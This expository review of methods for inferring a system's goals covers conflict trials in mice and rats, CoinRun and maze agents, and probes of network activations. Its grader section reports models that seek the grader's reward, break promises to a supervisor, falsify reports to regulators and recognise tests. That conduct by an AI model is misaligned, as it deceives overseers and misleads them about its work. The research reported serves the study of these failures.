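These numbers are conservative, because MEG allows for the possibility that the mouse wants the cheese but is bad at getting it. When 50% of trials are conflict trials, the version of the cheese hypothesis that fits the data best is a mouse that moves at random. If the evaluator instead assumes that a mouse seeking cheese would find it 80% of the time in every trial, only the conflict trials help to tell the two goals apart. Each choice of the yellow ball then multiplies the odds in favour of "yellow" by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each choice of the white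 cheese divides them by 4. On average, the odds reach 20 to 1 after about 36 trials if 10% are conflict trials, 8 if 50% are, and 4 if all are. The 80% assumption is reasonable only if the mouse can recognise white cheese as easily as yellow.

These are all averages, and a short run of trials can mislead. If a mouse picks the ball in three of four conflict trials, the odds are 16 to 1, but if it picks the ball in only two, the odds are even.

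### Making the goals disagree

An entailed goal needs a more careful design. If one end has cheese and the other has an equally filling portion of grain, a mouse that wants any food has no reason to prefer either end, and it may go to the cheese out of habit. If the choice is instead between a crumb of cheese and a large heap of grain, a mouse that wants food should go to the grain, while one that wants only cheese should still go to the cheese. A mouse that likes both but prefers cheese might also take the grain, so the experimenter should vary the amounts. To test "cheese before noon", the experimenter could let the mouse choose between a small piece of cheese at 11:55 and a large one at 12:05.

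*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines when a maze distinguishes an intended goal from a proxy, a rival goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. A maze is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal.

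Under this definition, whether a situation is distinguishing depends on which goal is intended and which is the proxy. Suppose the intended goal is cheese, the proxy is food, and a maze offers equal portions of cheese and grain. The maze is distinguishing because going to the grain is ideal for a food-seeker but useless for getting cheese. If food is the intended goal and cheese the proxy, the same maze is non-distinguishing because going to the cheese is ideal for both. Even in a distinguishing maze, behavior may not reveal the proxy, since a food-seeker may happen to choose the cheese.

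### Changing how actions lead to outcomes

An experimenter can also change what the system's actions do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. It reaches the side it heads for 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left gets it with probability 0.3.

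Now suppose the ice changes, so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Heading *left* gives the better chance, because the mouse will probably slide right. Moving the cheese to the left also makes heading left better, as long as the ice stays as it was. These two changes are enough to separate three candidate goals:

| What the experimenter changes | "Head right" | "End up on the right" | "Get the cheese" |
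|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | Right | Right |
| The ice usually reverses the movement | Right | Left | Left |
| The cheese is usually on the left | Right | Right | Left |
| Both | Right | Left | Right |

The mouse has to be able to learn about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese for only one day, a mouse that heads for the usual side may still want the cheese but not know it has moved. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish ordinary variables, such as where the mouse lands in one trial, from mechanism variables, which determine how an ordinary variable depends on its causes. The probability of slipping and the mouse's decision rule are both mechanism variables. A change to a mechanism variable lasts through many trials, so the mouse has time to adapt.

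The same method can test whether the mouse values its position as an end in itself. The experimenter stops the mouse's landing position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. Unlike guaranteeing the cheese, this breaks the link between position and cheese without giving the mouse anything.

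Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that varies one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, and labels some variables as decisions and others as things the agent values. They prove that the algorithm finds the right labels under several assumptions, including that the agent chooses the best policy after every change and never switches policy without a reason.

Many systems fail the test because they have stopped learning. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in the same way, because the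 finished policy usually can't adapt unless someone retrains it. An evaluator who changes such a system's environment without retraining it learns which goal its fixed behavior happens to serve there, and can learn about the goal of the training process by retraining it.

This distinction matters in one of their examples, a content recommender. Earlier researchers had proposed rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, to discourage it from changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If users started to react differently to recommendations, the click data would change, then the model's predictions, and then the recommender's policy. The recommender would adapt to how people's opinions respond to its recommendations, which is a sign that it influences them in a goal-directed way.

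The result depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the model leaves out what the agent really values, their algorithm labels the direct causes of that missing variable as what the agent values. A model of the icy maze without a variable for the cheese would imply that the mouse valued being on a particular square.

MacDermott, Tom Everitt and colleagues raise a further objection to the method in *Discovering Agents*, which MacDermott and Everitt also worked on. The method doesn't determine which variables are mechanisms, so an evaluator can draw the three-variable model of the mouse with or without mechanism variables. The algorithm finds an agent only when they are included, though both versions describe the same mouse. MEG gives both versions the same score.

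The idea of repeated trials partly answers this, because it ties the label to something an experimenter does, but it leaves open how long a change must last. If the cheese moves every minute, its position is an ordinary variable. If it moves once a year, its position is a mechanism, and if it moves every week, its position could be either. An evaluator can avoid the question by scoring each candidate goal before and after the change. MacDermott and colleagues similarly propose applying MEG to behaviour under interventions, because a goal that predicts behaviour only in familiar conditions may be spurious.

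### Rats that have had enough of one food

Psychologists use outcome devaluation as a standard way to change whether an outcome matters to an animal. In these experiments, a rat learns to press one lever for one food and another for a different food. The experimenter then lets the rat eat as much as it likes of one of the foods, often for an hour, and immediately afterwards gives it access to both levers.

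Suppose a rat has learned to press two levers that deliver different foods, and then eats one of the foods until it is tired of it. If the rat presses each lever for the specific food that lever delivers, it should press less on the lever for the food it has just eaten. If it presses for food of any kind, it may press less on both levers, but it has no reason to favour one. If it presses out of habit, the meal should make little difference.

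For the first few minutes of the test, the levers deliver nothing. Otherwise the rat could discover during the test that it no longer enjoyed one of the foods, and choose based on that discovery. *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* explains that without deliveries, the rat has to rely on what it learned earlier about which lever produces which food. In that experiment, the levers delivered nothing for five minutes and then worked for fifteen. The second period let the researchers check that the meal had lowered the food's value and that the rats could choose sensibly with feedback.

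The effect can be strong. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, two groups of rats with different brain lesions filled up on one food before the test, eating an average of 9.9 grams in one group and 5.5 in the other. Both groups then markedly preferred the lever for the food they still valued. If the meal had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments (F(1,12) = 37.8). After the test, the researchers offered the rats both foods and confirmed that they ate less of the one they had already filled up on.

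A choice between two levers works better than a single lever. *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* reports a nine-minute test in which 14 rats had only one lever at a time. They pressed less for the devalued food in the first three minutes, but the difference was unclear after that. The researchers suggest that the effect was weaker than in their earlier experiment because the rats had no competing lever to press. The foods were sucrose and maltodextrin solutions. Both are carbohydrates, so a simple need for energy would not explain why rats full of one pressed less for it than for the other.

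With one lever, the experimenter also needs to rule out general fullness, because a full mouse might press less for anything. The mice in *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* took the test twice, once after eating the pellets they had worked for and once, as a control for fullness, after eating their ordinary grain.

An experiment's design can affect whether behavior appears goal-directed or habitual. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* used one lever and concluded that repeated cocaine had made rats press out of habit. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* used two levers and two foods, which encourages goal-directed action. In that experiment, all three groups of rats pressed less for the food they had just eaten (F(1,27) = 26.33), and the drug treatment made no clear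 difference. Cocaine may promote habits only under some conditions, so an evaluator who ran just one of these experiments could easily draw too broad a conclusion about the drug.

### The agents that ran past the coin

The best-known conflict trials in machine learning are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; presented at a conference in 2022), which also describes the agents that ran to the corner of a maze instead of the cheese. Its main example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else is worth any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the goals "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same moves.

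The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent sometimes got the coin anyway because the coin was in its way, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, shows why this comparison is needed. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the researchers thought the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. When they watched the trained agent play, it kept moving right past the coin. A coin directly on the path to the exit makes a poor conflict trial because an agent pursuing either goal will pick it up.

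These results fit another goal besides "go right". Every training level ended in a wall, so the agent might have been trying to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

The agent had two parts, one that chose its moves and one that estimated how much reward would follow. The estimates were highest just before the wall and did not change noticeably when a coin was present. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

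Another of their experiments closely resembles the choice between white cheese and a yellow ball. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. This agent favoured colour, whereas the agents that Brown and Young trained on coloured shapes tended to favour shape. An untested system may therefore prefer a different feature from a tested one.

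Another experiment separated a means, collecting keys, from its end, opening chests. The agent used up one key for each chest it opened, and only the chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to collect the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which it already had.

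More varied training can correct these goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

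Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why rare conflicts may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, 3% of training mazes are distinguishing, and training stops when the agent is within 0.05 of the best possible average. An agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.03 on average, so training can stop while the agent still has the wrong goal. Their theorem doesn't imply that this will happen, and the agents trained with 2% random coins show that it doesn't have to.

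To address this, they search for the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, and train it on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the search will keep moving the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the problem. In their experiments, existing versions reduced it but did not always remove it. An evaluator could use the same search to find conflict trials without first guessing the rival goal, but would need a reliable measure of success at the intended goal, even in strange mazes.

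### A grader and its developers

For a language model, an important pair of candidate goals is "do what the developers want" and "do what the grader rewards". The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers during training. As long as it rewards what the developers want, both goals lead to the same answers.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied four intermediate versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They first tried simple conflict trials. In one, a user asked for an odd number while accompanying data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and a late version of the model gave an even number.

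Such trials are unreliable because the model may notice that it is being tested. In some transcripts, models chose the users' preference over the grader's, reasoning that graders would reward this. A newer model, GPT-5.5, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. These transcripts show that a model that wants to please its grader can pass a conflict trial by working out who the real grader is, but Højmark and colleagues picked them as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

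The researchers therefore changed what o3 believed before the trial began. They had a language model write thousands of fictional articles, memos and training manuals describing the preferences of the grader and of some other party, then trained o3 further on them. None of the documents described how an AI system behaved, so o3 had no example to copy.

Teaching the model only about the grader's preferences would not have separated the two goals, because a model trying to please users might infer that users shared those preferences and write the same style of code. The researchers saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned that European law favoured a certain style, it concluded that the leadership must agree with the law and adopted the style.

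They solved this by giving the two parties opposite preferences and training two copies of each model. In one copy, the grader prefers style f and the other party prefers the alternative. In the second copy, the preferences are the other way round. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, the measure is:

R(grader prefers f, other party doesn't) − R(other party prefers f, grader doesn't)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. For their main comparisons, the researchers used the difference in log-odds instead, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

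To check the method, the researchers applied it to models whose goals they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party in every comparison. On three other sets of tasks, it usually did so, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame the training of that copy, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. That explanation is plausible, but it means their test was not a complete success.

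With o3, they began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared the grader with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional European law. On average over 14 sets of tasks, late versions sided with the grader more than early ones did, clearly on some sets but with mixed evidence on others. When neither party was the grader, the preference changed comparatively little. If later versions had merely learned the documents' content better, preferences should have changed in all the comparisons.

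The researchers then used the same method on honesty. In a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often it broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

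The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so the 9% rate is more informative. It shows that the model nearly always kept its promise when it believed that the grader valued honesty, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

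In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, made the promise and broke it. But written reasoning doesn't always show what a model is aiming for. In another set of tests, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but mentioned graders in only 30–32%.

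The method also distinguished models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. When models chose between two ways of building a list, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

These results come from mostly short programming tasks, and the rise over training comes from a single run. Since the o3 versions had no safety training, the results also don't show how the released model would behave. The documents might have made the grader more vivid or believable than the alternatives, which would bias every comparison in its favour. This bias could not explain a change between versions given the same documents, so the rise is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

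A result of zero would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the models acted on them. Højmark and colleagues found no clear sign that the models doubted the documents, but more capable models might. In *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, an online discussion of the study, one of the researchers says that today's models could probably be trained to be highly aware of false facts. Such a model could recognise the test even though nothing in the prompt revealed it.

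### Other explanations for a clear result

A mouse that chooses a yellow ball over white cheese may want something yellow, or it may never have seen white cheese and not know that it is food. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained on a coin in one place might not recognise it anywhere else. In such cases, the system's choice in a conflict trial depends on what it can recognise as well as what it wants.

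The experimenter can check that the mouse recognises white cheese as worth having by offering it with nothing at the other end and seeing whether the mouse reliably goes to it. Letting the mouse eat white cheese at home beforehand would also help. But if it eats the cheese during the conflict trials, it may learn to prefer white things, and its preferences in the later trials would then differ from those in the earlier ones. This is another reason to withhold the reward during the test, as the rat experiments did.

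Unfamiliar situations can also make a system less competent, so an agent may miss the coin because it gets stuck rather than because it pursues another goal. Langosco and colleagues separated these cases with a method from Orseau and colleagues, which tests whether behaviour is better described as that of an agent with a goal or a device that follows fixed rules. They treated every open square of a small grid as a possible goal. When an agent went to the goal's old location, the negative log probability of its behaviour was 14.1 under the agent description and 30 under the device description. Lower values mean a better fit, so a goal explained this behaviour far better. When an agent got stuck after starting from a new place, the values were 72 and 69, which slightly favoured the device description.

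Arghal and colleagues list the conditions under which designed environments could in principle identify a system's goal. The observer must see everything relevant and be free to design the environments, and the system must maximise its utility and generalise perfectly to new situations. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. An evaluator can still learn from conflict trials when the conditions don't hold, but has to allow for mistakes unrelated to the goal.

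Finally, a third goal may fit all the results. The mouse that prefers the yellow ball might want whatever is brightest, and the experimenter could test this by offering it a dull yellow ball and a shiny white one. The rat that avoids the food it has just eaten might simply want a change. The late version of o3 might care about the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek approval so that its developers will not modify it. Højmark and colleagues say their method doesn't distinguish between these two motives, because both make the model do what it thinks the grader rewards.

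More kinds of trial can separate more goals. If each kind offers two choices, n kinds have 2ⁿ possible patterns of results, so three well-chosen kinds can tell apart up to eight goals. However, some goals will always agree on every trial so far and differ on one that nobody has run, much as many reward functions can fit the same behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning. The evaluator can't test every conflict between goals, and should start with those that the system is most likely to meet in use, or where a wrong choice would do the most harm.

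## Looking inside the system, and whether its goal is a matter of fact

Suppose two mice always run to the yellow cheese, and neither has yet been offered white cheese or a yellow ball. The brain cells that set each mouse's direction respond to the smell of cheese in one mouse and to the color yellow in the other. An experimenter who found those cells could predict how each mouse would choose in a conflict trial between white cheese and a yellow ball without running it, which would be useful if the trial were expensive or dangerous.

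Internal evidence might also distinguish goals that no behavioral trial can. For example, two heating systems might both keep a room at 20 °C. One stores the number 20 and compares it with the thermometer reading, while the other stores 68 and first converts the reading to Fahrenheit. They behave identically in every room, but a fault in the conversion would change the temperature only with the second system. The internal difference therefore affects behavior only when something alters the system itself. Representationalists might call it a difference between goals, while Dennett would say the two systems have the same goal and are just built differently.

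### How a probe works

A neural network's weights are numbers, set by training, that determine how strongly its units influence one another. Its activations are the values those units take on a particular input. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from the activations or weights. A researcher builds one by recording the activations for many inputs, labeling each with the fact of interest (such as where the cheese was), training the classifier on most of these examples and testing it on the rest. If it predicts well, the network carries that information in a form the classifier can use. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, while a non-linear probe can find more complicated patterns but is also more likely to compute the answer itself rather than find it in the network.

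The main difficulty in probing for goals is getting labels. A researcher knows where the cheese was in each maze but doesn't know the network's goal, which is what the probe is meant to detect. One solution is to train networks in ways that should give them different goals, and label each network by its training.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried a version of this, though they asked whether a system is goal-directed rather than which goal it has. They assumed that a system rewarded for only a few outcomes has to plan further ahead, and so should be more goal-directed. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies received a correction on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on only one random token per text. They trained a classifier on the activations of these copies, then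 applied it to new copies trained on a different set of problems. As expected, it rated the copies corrected on one token as the most goal-directed, followed by those corrected on ten, then those corrected on all.

This shows that activations contain information about how a model was trained, but not that a model corrected on fewer tokens is more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera also report a failed test in which they changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy for a simulated taxi so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Their classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

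### Editing a network's picture of the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, avoided the labelling problem by looking for a network's internal representation of the cheese's location and then changing that representation. They used one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with the cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, this agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

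In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues allowed for the length of the path, so the agent seems to respond to cheese that looks close. The goal "the cheese if it is near, otherwise the corner" therefore describes the agent better than either goal alone.

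A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was. They replaced the values in these channels with values recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels mainly carry the location of the cheese.

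They could also redirect the agent by raising one of 32,768 activations, at a chosen point on the grid. The agent often went to the matching place in the maze, though less reliably when that place was far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

This is close to what a representationalist asks for, which is an inner state that represents a place and helps cause the agent to go there. But it doesn't show whether the channels track cheese or anything yellow, because a channel that tracked yellow things would also have high values wherever yellow cheese was. To find out, an evaluator could show the network a maze with a yellow ball and check whether the channels respond to it. Internal evidence therefore needs varied inputs for the same reason behavioural evidence does, although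 the evaluator can present them without letting the system act.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues have made the fullest attempt so far to combine the two kinds of evidence for a language model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text grid with one symbol each for walls, open squares, the agent and the square it had to reach. The model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to dense mazes. The researchers made ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the agent ten times on each grid.

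Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy. This is evidence against goals such as "go right", which had explained why the agents ran past the coin.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. Whatever the cause, describing the agent's goal as "reach the goal square" leaves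 out the key's influence on its moves.

For the internal evidence, they recorded activations at three of the model's layers, just before and just after its written reasoning. A probe took the activations and the coordinates of one square and predicted what was there. Repeating this for every square produced a map. With activations from the middle layer before reasoning, a non-linear probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% in grids 11 squares wide. A linear probe identified only 39.1% in those grids. The maps marked several squares as the agent or the goal, but the best guess was on average within two steps of the right place.

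Arghal and colleagues then checked each move against the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map:

| Width of grid | Moves that were best on the true grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

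On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness, a distinction that is hard to draw from behaviour alone.

The evidence is weaker than the average suggests, though. The true grid fits the agent's moves at least slightly better than the decoded map at every size, and a wrong move will sometimes fit a wrong map by chance. The fit improved when the researchers considered several likely positions for the agent and the goal, but considering more positions also gives every move more chances to count as right.

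They also trained a probe to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't work out later moves from earlier ones. Using activations from after the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% using activations from before. But it did best at getting the first five moves all correct when it used activations from before the reasoning, succeeding 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to read from the activations, but the longer plan harder to read.

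These probes give evidence about the agent's beliefs and plans, but none of them detects what it wants. The label "goal" on the decoded map refers to the square marked G, and an agent trying to avoid that square would also have to represent it. The evaluator still has to infer the agent's desire by combining this evidence with the agent's behaviour.

### Information that doesn't control the action

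A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Arghal and colleagues tested for this by replacing activations with ones recorded when the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer changed the move, but this result is less informative because it replaces nearly everything the model has computed at those points in the text. The researchers suggest the relevant information is spread across layers.

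Some of the same researchers continued this work in a grid with a key and a door. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) decoded the model's beliefs and also inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. The inferred values predicted only 45.2% of its moves in a held-out test, or 29.2% when the model had to answer without reasoning. Guessing among four moves would give 25%, so these values are a rough guide at best.

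The researchers could use a probe to estimate how decided the model was from its activations near the end of the reasoning. But when they added a pattern associated with a particular move to those activations, the model switched to that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random pattern. Replacing the whole state of the last 12 tokens with one from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Editing the written reasoning worked far better. Adding a sentence that called the model's second choice correct switched its preference every time when the model had given its first choice less than 70% probability, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%.

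In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still walked into it. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) found a similar gap between belief and action in another kind of agent failure. The correct belief could be read from the activations, but changing it did not affect the action.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that store and stabilise information about a goal from those that only appear to have one. The maze network partly passes such a test. For GPT-OSS-20B the evidence is inconclusive, since an edit can fail just because it was made in the wrong place. The maze network was easier to test because it has only 3.5 million weights and its channels are laid out like the maze.

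### The experiment with 1,000 networks

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there are goals inside networks to find. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the groups' centres and spreads differed between tasks. The researchers then used probes to try to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the probes' limitations may explain this, but they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

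A tiny network shows how a probe on weights can fail even when the answer is there. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second. Task A is to multiply by 6, and task B is to multiply by −6. These four networks all do their tasks perfectly:

| Task | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| A | −2 | −3 |
| B | 2 | −3 |
| B | −2 | 3 |

Both weights average zero for each task, and no weighted sum of the two can separate A from B. The product of the weights does separate A from B, and so does each network's output when the input is 1. Larger networks have many more ways to store the same function, since reordering their hidden units also leaves the function unchanged. A non-linear probe could in principle learn to separate the tasks despite this variation, but it might need far more than 1,000 examples.

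The experiment shows that raw weights are hard to compare across separately trained networks. There is still a fact about which task each network learned, because anyone could find out by running the network on a few points.

It also has little bearing on activations within one network. Mini and colleagues, who picked channels by eye, and Arghal and colleagues, who trained probes, each studied a single network, where a given unit is the same unit from one input to the next. They recorded its activations on known inputs, which is like giving the tiny network the number 1. Xu and Rivera compared several models, but all started as the same copy of Llama, so their units probably still matched. The difficulty would return if an evaluator trained a probe on one network's activations and used it on another network trained from scratch.

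### Many mechanisms for one goal

Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if different physical arrangements can produce it. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that being directed towards cheese is such a property. It may look the same in a mouse, a robot and a neural network even though a different mechanism produces it in each, and one system may contain several such mechanisms. A probe that looks for a single internal pattern would miss the other mechanisms.

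This is a good argument against a universal goal detector but a weaker one against studying systems one at a time, since an evaluator can look for whatever mechanism a particular system uses. It does limit what an evaluator can conclude from a negative result. If Mini and colleagues had disabled the 11 channels and the agent had still found the cheese, they could not have ruled out an inner representation of cheese, because the network has other ways of tracking the cheese.

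A system might also have no explicit representation of its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a mouse can reach a goal without one, citing research by El-Gaby and colleagues in which cells in mice's brains tracked the animals' progress through a task. A probe for the goal's location might then find nothing. However, progress must be towards something, and an experimenter can find out what by changing the task and watching when the signal rises. Arghal and colleagues decoded a similar signal from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, which gave its distance from the goal to within about three steps.

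### Goals that depend on the outside world

The other conceptual objection is that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard's examples include the mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, a therapist who tells a client that she is really looking for recognition, and an astronomer who tells an astronaut heading for the Evening Star that she is on her way to Venus.

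If they are right, even a perfect description of the system's internals could leave out part of its goal. But the three cases are quite different. The Evening Star *is* Venus, so any voyage that reaches one reaches the other. The astronaut's internal states might include a name for the Evening Star and nothing about Venus, but "get to Venus" predicts her destination just as well. Someone who treats equivalent goals as one goal can say that she has a single goal and that the astronomer has told her a fact about it. Her ignorance might still affect what she does, since she may not press a button marked "Venus" on the control panel.

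Cheese can be separated from yellow things, so a conflict trial can test which of them the mouse is searching for. Even if the mouse prefers yellow things, it may still be searching for cheese in a sense, because cheese was the reward that taught it to search. Kenton and colleagues similarly distinguish the goal of a training process from the goal of the finished policy. The therapist's claim could also be tested, at least roughly, by seeing whether the client stops searching once she has recognition.

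Externalism is therefore a reason not to infer a goal from internal states alone. Researchers generally don't do this anyway. Mini and colleagues called their channels cheese-tracking because of where the cheese was in the maze, which they could not have learned from the activations without the mazes.

### Why it is hard to define a goal by what a system would do

Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains why it is difficult to define a system's goal through its behaviour in possible situations as well as actual ones. Philosophers in the mid-twentieth century proposed that a system is directed towards an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points and compensates for disturbances along the way. A falcon hunting its prey does both. But the definition is hard to apply when a system fails to reach its goal. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole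 and nothing comes out, its behaviour is consistent with wanting to catch a mouse, and also with wanting to catch a bird.

The obvious repair is to say that the cat is after a mouse if it *would* have pursued and caught a mouse that appeared. Philosophers have tried to define dispositions in the same way, for example by saying that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Tugby shows that both definitions face the same kinds of counterexample:

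| Counterexample | Disposition | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| A *fink* removes the property as soon as the test begins | A device cuts the power to a live wire the moment something touches it | The owner offers salmon the moment the mouse appears, and the cat loses interest in the mouse |
| An *antidote* leaves the property in place but blocks its effect | Boron rods stop a chain reaction in a pile of uranium | Strange shadows make a bird of prey miss its target |
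| A *mimicker* produces the effect without the property | Somebody who hates the noise of styrofoam tears up a tough dish whenever it is struck | A cat waiting for a mouse would also go after a bowl of cream |

Philosophers have responded by adding conditions that rule out interference. But nobody can list everything that might interfere, and a definition that includes "unless something prevents it" is trivially true.

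Tests of AI systems have similar weak points. A language model that recognises a conflict trial and changes its behaviour is an example of a fink. If an agent wants cheese but can't recognise white cheese, its ignorance works like an antidote. A thermostat that passes Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention may be a mimicker.

Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property of a system, a kind of "power", which explains what the system would do but isn't defined by it. A trial is then evidence of a goal, just as a voltage tester's reading is evidence that a wire is live. An electrician doesn't need a definition of "live" that covers every strange device, only a reason to think that no such device is present. Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that a counterfactual definition is impossible, and he admits that it isn't clear how a power could be directed at a goal that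 can't be achieved.

But calling the goal a power doesn't tell us which power the cat has, and its crouching is still consistent with pursuing either the mouse or the bird. Another option is to say that the cat's inner representation determines its goal. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems can't literally have such representations. That is a problem for a general theory that has to cover thermostats, but much less of a problem for an evaluator studying a network whose representations can be found and edited.

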